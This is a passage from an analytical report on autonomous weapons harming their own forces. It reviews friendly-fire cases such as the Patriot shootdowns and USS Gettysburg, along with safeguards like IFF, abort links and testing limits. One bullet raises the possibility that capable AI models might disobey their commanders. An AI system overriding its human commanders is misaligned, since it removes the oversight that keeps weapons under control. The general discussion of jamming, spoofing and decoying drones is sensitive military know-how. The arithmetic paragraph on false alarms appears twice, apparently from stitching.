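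This argument is strong against a ban on weapons that target people, because a country that gave them up could lose battles to one that kept them. It is weaker against rules that protect the side launching the weapons, because a rival gains no advantage from drones that attack its own infantry. If every army wants a reliable off switch anyway, a treaty requiring one would put the countries that obey it at almost no disadvantage.

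Opponents of a treaty could correctly answer that safeguards sometimes reduce combat power. A recall link, for instance, may give an enemy a signal to detect or jam. But this weakens the argument from self-interest, because it would give an army under pressure a reason to leave the safeguard out.

The same tension surfaced in Geneva in September 2026, when American and Russian negotiators had a requirement that autonomous weapons work "predictably" and "reliably" removed from the draft, The Insider reports, following the Washington Post. Armies that want reliable weapons would seem to lose little by promising to build them. They might reply, as Israel does, that reliability is a practical aim rather than a legal rule, and that they don't want foreign lawyers deciding whether they have achieved it. This position is coherent, but it leaves soldiers with only their own army's assurance that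 the weapons are reliable.

### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement comes down to questions that evidence could help to answer:

- How often have autonomous weapons hit their own side? The ICRC warns of harm to combatants as well as civilians, while the United States points to decades of service. Known accidents prove that the danger is real, but working out a rate would also require knowing how often armies have used the weapons without harm.
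- Do safeguards work in combat? The argument from self-interest assumes that armies can build the protection they want, even while an enemy is jamming their radios and imitating their signals.
- Would AI models disobey their commanders? Israel said in 2019 that these weapons "will operate as designed and programmed by humans". Bengio and Russell doubt that this will hold for more capable AI, and experiments with current models can test part of their argument.
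- What rules do armies have in fact? General law leaves the details to each state, so the case for relying on it is only as good as the national rules that supply them, and some armies may have none.
- Could anyone enforce a treaty? If inspectors cannot detect a hidden autonomous mode, the fear of being the only side to comply is reasonable. If they can, that fear loses much of its force.

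## Weapons that have struck their own side

Automated weapons have killed people on their own side since at least 1944. Official inquiries into a few of these accidents have published what the machine and its crew did. The accidents are a fair test of the argument that armies will fix such faults out of self-interest, without a treaty.

### A torpedo, two guns and some drone boats

In the early hours of 25 October 1944, the American submarine USS Tang fired its last torpedo at a Japanese transport in the Taiwan Strait. The crew had chosen the target, and the torpedo only had to hold its course, but its steering failed and it curved left in a circle. The captain, Richard O'Kane, saw it coming and called for emergency speed, but the submarine could not get clear. The torpedo hit the stern about 20 seconds after launch, and 78 of the 87 men on board died.

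A torpedo of that kind cannot select a target, so it is not an autonomous weapon in the modern sense. But like the Ukrainian quadcopters near Bakhmut, it could not be recalled once launched. Navies later added a mechanical device that disables a torpedo if it turns too far back towards its launcher. Another submarine, USS Tullibee, had sunk itself in the same way seven months before Tang, but the US Navy learned this only after the war, from Tullibee's sole survivor.

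The Phalanx gun selects its own targets. On 4 June 1996, during an exercise west of Hawaii, the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri was practising with its Phalanx against a target towed by a US Navy A-6 attack aircraft. The gun tracked the aircraft instead and shot it down, though both crew members ejected and survived. Investigators concluded that the gunnery officer had given the order to fire while the A-6 was still within the gun's range. The remedy is a procedure that keeps the gun off until the towing aircraft is out of range. In 1991, during the Gulf War, an American frigate's Phalanx in automatic mode fired at decoy foil from the battleship USS Missouri. Four rounds hit the battleship, but nobody was killed.

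On 12 October 2007, during a live-fire exercise at Lohatla in South Africa, a twin-barrelled 35 mm anti-aircraft gun swung round and fired along the line of neighbouring guns, killing nine soldiers and wounding more than a dozen. Journalists at first suspected the gun's computer, but the army's inquiry blamed a broken pin in the mechanism that switches the gun between motor and hand operation. The accident is therefore better evidence about maintenance and mechanical design than about software choosing targets.

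The most recent malfunctions occurred in US Navy tests of drone boats, which Reuters reported in August 2025. One boat stalled off California, and another ran into it and over its deck while officials were trying to fix a software fault. In a separate test, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. The captain was rescued. Reuters attributed the accidents to both software failures and human error, and reported that the Pentagon had paused a contract with one supplier of the control software. Neither boat was firing, but a boat that accelerates by itself would be much more dangerous if it carried a warhead.

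### How Patriot took a Tornado for a missile

Patriot is a US Army system that uses radar and guided missiles to shoot down aircraft and incoming missiles. Hawley, who worked on the system for more than 35 years as an Army psychologist, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve firing, whereas in automatic mode, Patriot fires unless an operator stops it. The contractor adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built for the opening minutes of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where almost anything on the radar would be hostile. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft. When the Army first fielded it in 1984, crews had guidance not to use automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for semi-automatic operation, and after the 1991 Gulf War the Army came to rely on automatic mode.

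In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot was assigned to stop ballistic missiles, but it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a battery in Kuwait was watching for ballistic missiles when its screen showed a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The Tornado was descending towards its base at about 18,000 feet. The crew of the battery fired, killing both airmen instantly.

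The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found several causes, and fixing any one of them might have prevented the shootdown.

The computer's criteria for recognising a hostile missile were too loose. Patriot used the missile's flight profile and other characteristics, including its failure to answer an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, a radio signal that a friendly aircraft's equipment answers automatically. The programmers had written the profile to fit the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, so it also fit a jet starting its descent. The board thought the profile should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

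Identification failed on both sides. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had passed a check before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any challenge during the mission. The most likely explanation is a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning, so the crew would not have known to follow the procedures for flying home with broken IFF. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted this as a contributory factor, although the codes would not have helped if the power failure had disabled all the Tornado's IFF modes.

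The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so the crew contacted their battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The board thought that with this picture, the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed.

The crew had about one minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the Tornado would have changed course and the computer would probably have reclassified it. They had followed the rules for self-defence, and the American investigation also found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The crew made the decision to fire, but they had little information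 with which to overrule the label on the screen.

Within the next two days, a Patriot radar south of Najaf locked on to an American F-16. *Patriots Aim at Friendly Forces -- Again* (2003) reports that the pilot fired a missile that destroyed the battery's radar dish. Nobody was hurt, but the lock-on had put the battery's own crew in danger because the pilot took them for the enemy.

### The second shootdown

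After the loss of the Tornado, commanders left Patriot in automatic mode but kept its launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until somebody had taken a second look. This safeguard was in place when the next fatal accident happened.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier after a mission over central Iraq. According to the military's summary, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one Patriot battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. A second battery then detected what seemed to be the same missile heading for its position, and each report made the others more convincing.

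The summary did not explain why so many operators were wrong at once. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference with the radars. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains that when Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce a false ballistic missile track. If that is right, the batteries' reports were not independent, and their agreement was much weaker evidence than the operators thought.

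The Washington Post reported that the command centre ordered two missiles to be launched. According to Hawley, however, the officer in charge gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. Taking the launchers off standby removed the only barrier to firing, and the system fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the ballistic missile but found none, and the interceptor hit the nearby F/A-18, killing White.

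Hawley's version is probably more accurate, because it matches what soldiers told a reporter who had been embedded with the battery's battalion before the shootdown. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) reports that the order set off an automated launch before the crew could open a display showing whether the target was flying at the speed of a missile or of an aircraft. About 100 miles to the south, another battery's screen also misidentified White's companion aircraft as a missile. That crew had more time and, despite orders to launch, held their fire to examine the data, and the second jet got home. A day later, the battery that had shot White down lost contact with the command centre while its screen showed fifteen missiles at once. The battery had authority to fire, but its officers did not because they no longer trusted the screen.

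There had been warnings. Before the war, Riggs had watched operators in Kuwait nearly shoot down a Navy jet, until an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting at them not to fire. In an internal report, the Army later acknowledged that a battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion and that nobody had told the units in Kuwait. Tests had also shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, according to *Machine Failing*, but the Army neither corrected the fault nor taught operators about it. Hawley had described the general problem in a 1992 paper. This history counts against the argument from self-interest, because the Army had a motive to protect friendly pilots and much of the information it needed, yet that information didn't reach the people who could use it.

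### What changed after 2003

The Air Force's immediate remedy was to bar Patriot from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Patriot did not fire again in that campaign, but Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask for permission, so the order in effect took Patriot out of use. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot had to stop. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

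For the longer term, the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, recommended giving operators more control, linking air-defence systems so that they shared information, creating safe corridors for returning aircraft, and repairing the encrypted IFF. The IFF had performed "very poorly" in exercises before the war, and the board remained puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it. Britain's remedies were narrower and easier to carry out: an IFF check with a controlling authority after every take-off, and a cockpit warning for every way the Tornado's equipment could fail.

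The Army added oversight of decisions to fire, and it taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley found that training had not become much longer and that soldiers still left the job before they mastered it. In tests of new Patriot software, incidents like those of 2003 still happened, especially when events did not follow the script.

The American argument that better training could prevent such failures has some merit, since the crews had little practice with false alarms. But *Machine Failing* argues that the trouble began years earlier, when Raytheon and the Army settled the design before operators could point out its flaws. It also argues that even an experienced crew would have had little time or information to overrule the machine. Hawley blames both design and training. He concludes that a poorly trained crew turns a supervised weapon into "a de facto fully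 automated system", regardless of the rules on human control.

### From the Red Sea to the Strait of Hormuz

Many of the same faults occurred together again on the cruiser USS Gettysburg. On 22 December 2024, after an attack by Yemen's Houthi forces, the ship fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. The first hit its target after both crew members had ejected. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another jet, and the ship had also targeted a third jet without firing, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

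The Gettysburg uses Aegis, which can run much of an engagement automatically, but here the captain decided to fire, and he did so on false information. The ship's IFF was faulty, and its data link to the aircraft had failed for about three hours that evening. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the ship's operators changed shift while the jets were returning and that the new ones did not know about the IFF fault. They saw the friendly jets as unknown contacts, and the jets were then mistaken for anti-ship missiles. Someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us," but the battle watch captain did not give an order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

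Investigators held the ship's captain responsible, and the Navy removed him from command. The investigators also found that the Gettysburg had sailed with the carrier's group on only seven of the previous 45 days. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the IFF software fault also affected other ships, and since the accident the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies and started 15 training initiatives. The Navy committed this money only after losing a jet, although Aegis had been in service for four decades.

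Later losses are harder to attribute to automation. Kuwaiti forses shot down three American F-15Es on 1 March 2026, during the war with Iran, and all six crew survived. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from CENTCOM, the US command for the region, blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", which suggests ground-based missiles. Two days later, according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026), sources told the Wall Street Journal that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible, though Janes, the defence publisher, described the claim as uncorroborated. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* treats the case as a warning about AI, but that reading is weak if a pilot shot down all three aircraft.

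An American F-16 pilot ejected over the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026 and survived. According to the preliminary finding, the cause was "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (quoted in Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). The military has not disclosed whether software contributed to the targeting, so the case is not yet evidence for or against the danger that autonomous weapons pose to their own side.

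### Would people have done better?

In the same fortnight as the Patriot accidents, people made similar mistakes without a computer suggesting the target. According to the *Twenty-First Report* of the British Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, a British Challenger 2 tank fired on another outside Basra and killed two soldiers, and an American A-10 attack aircraft killed a third British soldier three days later. Patriot also caused three deaths. Another A-10 had fired on a company of US Marines at Nasiriyah on 23 March. The U.S. Air Force's *Friendly fire investigation findings released* (2004) attributed the attack to poor communications and a battle plan that changed during the fighting, and found that the pilots had acted appropriately on the information they had.

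Nearly the same causes would explain the Patriot cases. Crews fire on friendly forces when nobody has told them where those forces are, whether or not their weapons are automated. Better automation of the decision to fire would not have fixed the radios at Nasiriyah.

Automation changes how the mistakes happen. It can leave a crew a minute or less to decide, and the actions of the two Patriot crews that held their fire in April 2003 suggest that time and suspicion help prevent mistakes. Automation can also repeat one error in many places. A tank commander who misreads a silhouette makes one mistake, whereas a fault in shared software can mislead the crew of every ship or battery that runs it, as the Aegis IFF problem did. However, one good correction to shared software can also reach all of them.

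### Why nobody can calculate an accident rate

Equal numbers of deaths don't show that Patriot is as safe as a tank or an A-10, because a comparison needs a rate, such as shootdowns per flight or per shot fired. The Defense Science Board published unusually good figures for Patriot in Iraq, but even these allow very different answers. They list 41,000 coalition flights, up to 62 batteries from five countries, and nine engagements of Iraqi missiles in 30 days.

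| What the two Patriot shootdowns are divided by | Result |
| --- | --- |
| All 11 engagements, nine of them against real missiles | 18% hit friendly aircraft |
| 41,000 coalition flights | One shootdown per 20,500 flights |
| 62 batteries for 30 days, if all operated throughout | One shootdown per 930 battery-days |

*Machine Failing* gets 25% by adding the F-16 incident to both numbers. All these figures are correct, but they are useful for different purposes. A pilot would care most about the risk per flight, while a general deciding whether to let Patriot fire would want to know how often its targets are real threats. The board stressed that the batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very small chance of error could produce a shootdown. None of the figures measures how well a human crew would have done with the same radar picture.

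For most weapons, even this much is missing. No public register records how often armies use autonomous weapons, in which mode, or how often they nearly hit their own side. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified. Riggs reports that none of the electronic data recorders in White's case was working, and the Navy withheld many of the Gettysburg investigation's conclusions. Near misses would be the most useful data, because they outnumber deaths. According to IBTimes UK's *Intercepts Show Iranians Confused Over Who Downed US F-16* (2026), an unnamed American official described them as common in the Strait of Hormuz, but nobody has published a count.

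Volunteers working from newspaper reports cannot fill the gap. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 445* covers White's death, but it attributes the Army's Patriot to the Navy and lists it as an AI system. The public record is also biased towards aircraft, because a missing jet is hard to hide and usually leads to an inquiry. If a self-targeting drone killed two infantrymen in a trench in Ukraine, their unit might well blame the enemy, who flies similar drones. So the lack of reported cases there is weak evidence that there have been none.

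### Which dangers have occurred

Mistaken identity caused the losses of the Tornado, both F/A-18s and the A-6. Malfunctions sank the Tang and killed the soldiers at Lohatla, and they explain much of the trouble with the drone boats. The two causes can overlap, as when a malfunction in the Tornado's IFF contributed to its misidentification.

No enemy took over a weapon or deliberately tricked it into attacking its own side in any of these accidents. The Houthis and the Iraqis contributed only by being dangerous enough to make crews fire quickly. In White's case, friendly radars apparently created the false missile by accident, but an enemy who could do the same on purpose could turn Patriot against its own side without breaking into its computers.

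None of the machines pursued an aim of its own. Patriot's launch against White's jet comes closest to a conflict with a commander's wishes, because the system fired when the officer wanted only to prepare. But in automatic mode, the officer's order amounted to permission to fire. Patriot could not work out that a person might stop it, let alone prevent that, and the launches stopped when the Air Force withdrew Patriot's authority to fire.

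## Technical safeguards and how they fail

Some safeguards, such as identification equipment, testing and human supervision, make a weapon less likely to attack the wrong target. Others limit the harm once something has gone wrong. For example, a timer that disarms a lost drone can help even when nobody foresaw the fault.

### Identification friend or foe

Identification friend or foe (IFF) works like a password. A ship or missile battery challenges an aircraft, and a friendly aircraft's transponder sends the right reply. Asia Times notes that IFF can positively identify only friends. An aircraft that doesn't reply could be an enemy, an airliner or a friend with a dead transponder, as the Tornado probably was in 2003.

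The US military's newer version, Mode 5, fixes some of the older faults. According to *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5*, a report by the Pentagon's weapons-testing office (DOT&E), it encrypts both the challenge and the reply, so an enemy can't easily fake an answer. Transponders reply after a random delay so that answers from closely spaced aircraft don't overlap. Just before firing, a weapon can also send a "lethal interrogation", a last challenge that DOT&E says draws a reply even from a transponder on standby.

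These safeguards don't help when the equipment is broken. Air Force Times (2025) reports that the strike group of the cruiser Gettysburg left a series of identification friend or foe (IFF) failures essentially unaddressed in the weeks before the ship shot down an American jet in 2024. According to Task & Purpose, the crew members on watch were also poorly trained. An IFF set that sometimes fails may be more dangerous than none if its operators still treat a missing reply as a sign of an enemy.

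Assuming that an unidentified aircraft is friendly is also dangerous. In January 2024 an enemy drone killed American troops at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) cites preliminary reports suggesting that the defenders may have mistaken it for a returning American drone. Infantry and trucks generally carry no transponders, so a drone hunting over trenches has to identify targets by appearance.

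Even very accurate identification produces many false alarms when enemies are rare. Suppose 1,000 aircraft fly past a battery and 10 of them are hostile. The battery's software flags 99% of the hostile aircraft and, by mistake, 1% of the friendly ones:

- Hostile aircraft flagged: 0.99 × 10 = 9.9
- Friendly aircraft flagged: 0.01 × 990 = 9.9

Suppose identification software correctly classifies 99% of hostile aircraft and 99% of friendly ones. If 10 of 1,000 aircraft are hostile, it flags an average of 9.9 hostile aircraft and 9.9 friendly ones, so half of those flagged are friendly. If only 1 of the 1,000 is hostile, it flags an average of 0.99 hostile aircraft and 9.99 friendly ones, so about 91% of those flagged are friendly. The software is as accurate as before, but the crew should now respond to an alarm very differently, and nothing on the screen shows this. A weapon designed for heavy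 enemy air attack, as Patriot's automatic mode was, can therefore become dangerous to its own side in a war where the enemy rarely flies.

A second check helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. Suppose IFF is as accurate as the software and the battery fires only when both indicate an enemy. The share of its targets that are friendly then falls from 50% to 1% with 10 hostile aircraft, and from 91% to about 9% with one. But if the same fault misleads both checks, the second raises confidence without improving accuracy, as apparently happened when several Patriot batteries reported the same false missile.

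### Limits on area, time and targets

Commanders can limit where and for how long a weapon may attack, even when they can't be sure what it will attack. Before launch, the operator marks an area on a map and sets a time limit. The weapon's computer checks its position and clock against these limits and permits an attack only inside them. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish test in January 2026 in which a drone chose and bombed a target within limits that people had drawn on a map, while a pilot stood by. The Ukrainian quadcopters that hunted for targets near Bakhmut in 2024 had no pilot standing by, so the boundary was the main protection for Ukrainian troops.

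The time limit has to expire before friendly troops could reach the drone's operating area. If the nearest soldiers are two kilometres from the edge of the area and walk at 4 km/h, they need half an hour to reach it, so a drone that deactivates after 25 minutes would be inactive when they arrived. In vehicles at 30 km/h, they would arrive in four minutes, while the drone was still active. The soldiers also need to know about the limit for it to protect them, and a unit that has lost its radio may not.

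The boundary can also end up in the wrong place. If false satellite signals cause a drone to calculate its position as three kilometres too far east, the area it treats as permitted shifts three kilometres west. If its own army's trenches are in that shifted area, the safeguard will permit attacks on them.

Drone makers have a partial answer to this problem, developed mainly to keep drones flying under jamming. The drone's computer compares the roads, rivers and terrain in its camera images with satellite pictures stored before take-off (Euromaidan Press, 2026). Radio interference can't change these landmarks, but snow, smoke or darkness could hide them, and a drone that can't match the ground to its pictures should presumably not be allowed to attack.

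Limits on target type don't fully protect users, since a drone that attacks only tanks still endangers friendly tank crews. A limit on the number of attacks is cruder but more dependable. It can't prevent the first mistaken attack, but it caps how many can follow. A small attack drone can attack only once because it destroys itself on impact, whereas an automatic gun can keep firing until its magazine is empty.

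### Calling a weapon back

An abort command is the most flexible safeguard. The operator sends a coded message, the weapon's receiver checks the code, and the weapon breaks off its attack or disarms. This works whether the weapon has misread a target or the situation has changed, provided somebody notices in time. The margin can be small, as with the Gettysburg's second missile, which was deactivated before impact, according to The Washington Times.

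The command needs a working link, and an enemy can jam a link or try to seize it. If designers remove the link, the enemy has nothing to jam, but nobody can recall the weapon. If they keep it, they must decide what the weapon does when contact is lost. Every choice has a cost:

| When contact is lost, the weapon | Benefit | Danger or cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| carries on with the attack | Jamming does not save the target | Nobody can correct a mistake |
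| returns to its launch point | The army may recover it | An armed and possibly lost drone flies towards its own troops |
| circles until contact returns | The operator may regain control | It uses up its battery, perhaps above friendly troops |
| disarms or destroys itself | A mistake ends quickly | An enemy can stop every such weapon by jamming |

A weapon with an ordinary abort command continues its attack if it receives no signal. Designers can reverse this by having the operator's station send a short "continue" signal every few seconds, so that the weapon stops when the signals do, much as a train brakes when the driver lets go of a dead man's handle. This is much safer for troops near the target, but it also lets an enemy stop the weapon as effectively by jamming the signal as by shooting it down.

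Armies resist programming drones to abort when they lose contact, because this can stop far more attacks on the enemy than on friendly troops. In a hypothetical case, an army launches 100 drones, two of which are heading for friendly troops, and jamming cuts the link to 50. On average, one of those two is among the jammed drones, so the army can't recall it. If all the jammed drones abort, the army prevents that attack on its own side but loses 49 attacks on the enemy. A commander might accept this when friendly troops are close and each drone can kill a whole platoon, but most commanders at war probably would not for drones that cost a few hundred dollars and attack single vehicles.

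A link can also fail partially. Russian jamming has not completely disabled the control links of Ukraine's small drones, according to GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war*, but video remains a weak point for both sides. An operator who has lost video may still be able to send an abort command without knowing whether it is needed.

### What jamming has done in Ukraine

Ukrainian and Russian forces jam radio signals at the front so heavily that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach a target, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. Drones that stop or turn back when they lose contact are of limited use there. Designers have responded in several ways, only some of which preserve the ability to call off an attack.

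A fibre-optic cable is the best way to get an abort command to a drone despite jamming, unless the cable snags or breaks. Russia was the first to use these cables on a large scale. It has also used mesh networks, in which nearby drones relay each other's signals. A mesh can carry an abort command around a jammed area, but it adds radio links that an enemy can attack.

Ukraine has relied more on software in the drone, mainly last-mile guidance. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot with the call sign Mex described a strike from 20 kilometres away on what looked like a Russian tank, which he said would have been impossible without this guidance. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that AI-guided strikes had increased tenfold since the start of the year, according to Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold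 This Year, MoD Says*. The ministry says a human decides to use the technology.

Jamming has shifted what a weapon usually does when it loses contact with its operator from stopping towards continuing. How much this endangers the launching side depends on how long the weapon is beyond recall. At 100 km/h, a drone that starts steering itself 500 metres from a target that a person chose is beyond recall for 18 seconds, while one that flies 200 kilometres alone is beyond recall for two hours. An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that an error on a flight that long could make a drone a threat to friendly forces.

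Some drones leave it partly to software to decide what to do when they lose satellite navigation. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* reports that the Estonian company KrattWorks makes one that can either fly home or continue through the jamming until the signal returns. This is sensible for a scouting drone, but on an armed drone it would let software decide whether to leave the operator's reach.

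The makers of the Russian drone that hit Zaporizhzhia left out the link altogether. This has a second advantage because, as Hindustan Times points out, a drone with no link can't reveal where its operator is. Operators are targets too, so some armies may prefer a weapon they can't recall to one that exposes its crew's position. Better protection against jamming would therefore not be enough to bring back every abort link.

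### Weapons that disarm themselves

Self-destruction and self-deactivation work without a communications link. A self-destruct mechanism blows up the weapon or breaks up its warhead after a set time or event. Self-deactivation makes the weapon harmless without an explosion, for instance when the battery that powers its fuse runs out. The device that disables a circling torpedo is a safeguard of this kind.

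These mechanisms can work too late, too early or not at all. A timer set for 30 minutes won't stop a drone that turns back towards its users in the second minute. A self-destruct charge that goes off early can kill the soldiers carrying the weapon. Designers can reduce outright failures by combining two mechanisms that work differently. The 1996 rules on landmines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons require this for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. No more than 10% of the mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and with a backup that deactivates the mine, no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

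In a field of 1,000 such mines, up to 100 could therefore still be live after a month, but at most one after four months. These figures are design standards rather than measurements of real mines, but they show what engineers think simple mechanisms can achieve. They also show why a battery makes a good backup, since it runs down without any command, sensor or decision, even if the rest of the weapon fails.

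A drone is active for minutes instead of months, and its motor stops when the battery runs out. But the warhead may still be dangerous after the drone lands. Unless the fuse also stops working, a soldier who later finds the drone in a field faces much the same danger as from a mine.

If the timer that disarms a drone is software on its flight computer, one software crash or hack can disable both the timer and the computer. A separate timer circuit that cuts power to the fuse is harder to defeat, and an inspector can test it without understanding the targeting software.

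### Hacking and false signals

To turn a weapon on its users, an enemy would have to send it messages that it accepts as genuine. This is harder than jamming, which only requires a transmitter powerful enough to drown out the signal. That may be why GIS Reports found Russian forces much better at broad "noise" jamming than at systematically deceiving Ukrainian drones, even though the drones' frequency hopping could in theory be imitated.

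Encryption and authentication are the usual defence. The operator's station attaches to each command a code that only someone with a secret key can produce, and the weapon ignores commands without a valid code. The code should change each time, or an enemy could record a genuine message and send it again. The main weakness is the key, because soldiers have to load the right one before a mission and will sometimes lose equipment with keys inside. The Patriot crew in Kuwait had not loaded the right key for one of its IFF modes.

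Designers can also limit what an enemy can do with a stolen link. If the link carries only a "stop" command, an enemy who forges a message can disarm the weapon but not aim it at anyone. A link that also lets the commander send new targets or change the permitted area gives the commander more control, but a forger could use it to redirect the weapon. For a cheap drone, a stop-only link seems the better choice.

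Encryption does not stop an enemy from misleading a weapon through its sensors, which will accurately report a decoy, false satellite signals or a captured vehicle. Wreckage makes this easier. The computer from the Zaporizhzhia drone was unencrypted and held its list of targets and the terrain pictures it used for navigation. Anyone with that information knows which shapes the drone targets and could try to lure it towards the side that launched it. No army is publicly known to have done this.

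### Fixed settings and the limits of testing

A ban on learning during use keeps a weapon in the field the same as the one engineers tested. Software that adjusts itself after each attack could, for example, learn to target a certain silhouette even though half the vehicles with that silhouette are friendly. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the experts' group that meets in Geneva, would similarly keep a weapon from significantly changing its own mission settings without human intervention. Engineers can enforce such a rule fairly simply by storing the software and settings in memory that the weapon can't write to.

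Freezing the software makes tests more relevant, but they are still not sufficient. A frozen program can surprise its makers because it may encounter a situation they did not test. If the program makes plans, its behaviour can also change while its settings stay the same, because a new situation produces a new plan.

Even under ideal conditions, testing cannot prove that a weapon will never attack its own side. Suppose an army runs 3,000 realistic, independent trials of a drone, and the drone never attacks its own side. If the true chance of such an attack is p in each use, the chance of 3,000 clean trials is (1 − p)^3000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.001. At the usual 95% confidence level, the trials therefore rule out only failure rates higher than about 1 in 1,000.

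If the army uses the drone 20,000 times, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 20 attacks on its own troops. The real number could be zero, because a test with no such attacks only sets an upper limit on the rate. Lowering that limit to 1 in 20,000 would take about 60,000 trials without an attack on the army's own troops. A single such attack during the 3,000 trials would raise the limit to about 1 in 630.

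Real trials usually prove less than their number suggests. Three thousand flights at the same vehicle in the same field are not independent, because they repeat the same few trials. War also brings conditions that the tests did not cover. Suppose a drone never errs in the conditions that the army tested, but 5% of its uses are in heavy snow, where it attacks its own side 2% of the time. Out of 20,000 uses, 1,000 are in snow, and the drone attacks friendly troops in 20 of those. An intelligent enemy makes matters worse by looking for the conditions in which the weapon fails.

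Tests may also measure how well a weapon hits its target without measuring how safe it is for the side that launches it. In the demanding Ukrainian trials of September 2026, each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it, with the pilot's hands off the controls. A test of safety for the launching side would put friendly vehicles of the same model as the target on the range and count how often the drone attacked them.

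Software updates weaken the limit further, because the 3,000 trials tested the old version. A small change to improve recognition in rain might make friendly trucks look more like enemy ones. Strictly, the army should repeat all the trials after each update, but it has no time for that if it updates its drones every few weeks to keep up with jamming. It can instead rerun a smaller set of tests, especially the ones that earlier versions failed, and accept more uncertainty.

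Interchangeable software makes autonomous weapons harder to test. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes how Ukrainian firms develop standalone programs for navigation and target recognition that work on many kinds of drone. A program that performed well with one camera and airframe may not perform well with another. Hindustan Times reports that the American YFQ-44A, an uncrewed jet made by Anduril, has switched between two companies' autonomy programs in mid-flight. If an aircraft can use two programs, engineers need to test both, as well as the switch between them, when the new program has to adopt the limits that a commander gave the old one.

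### The human supervisor

A person watching the weapon is supposed to catch what the other safeguards miss. Whether people can do this depends largely on automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. This bias can lead people either to follow bad advice or to fail to act because the machine gave no warning.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports alarming results. In its first experiment, 135 people played drone operators. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with an enemy or ally symbol, and then had to remember which symbol one of the pictures had carried. A humanoid robot gave a random opinion, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

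Participants reversed their answer in 58.3% of the cases where the robot disagreed. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but after a disagreement their accuracy fell to 53.8%, close to chance. When the robot agreed, they almost always kept their answer and felt more confident in it, although the robot had no information about the right answer. The task was deliberately unlike real targeting, and participants could not see the picture with its symbol again. The study is therefore a poor guide to how an unhurried analyst with good images would decide, though it may be a better guide to how someone would decide with a jammed video feed and only a minute to do it.

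*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, using a task whose answers they could check. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as their own side's or the enemy's from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

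In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These figures include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimates, adjusted for differences between the groups, are about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public. Training may explain the gap, but the experiment can't prove it, because the cadets took part in 2025 and the public in 2022, and the cadets also did much better in the practice rounds (77% right against 52%).

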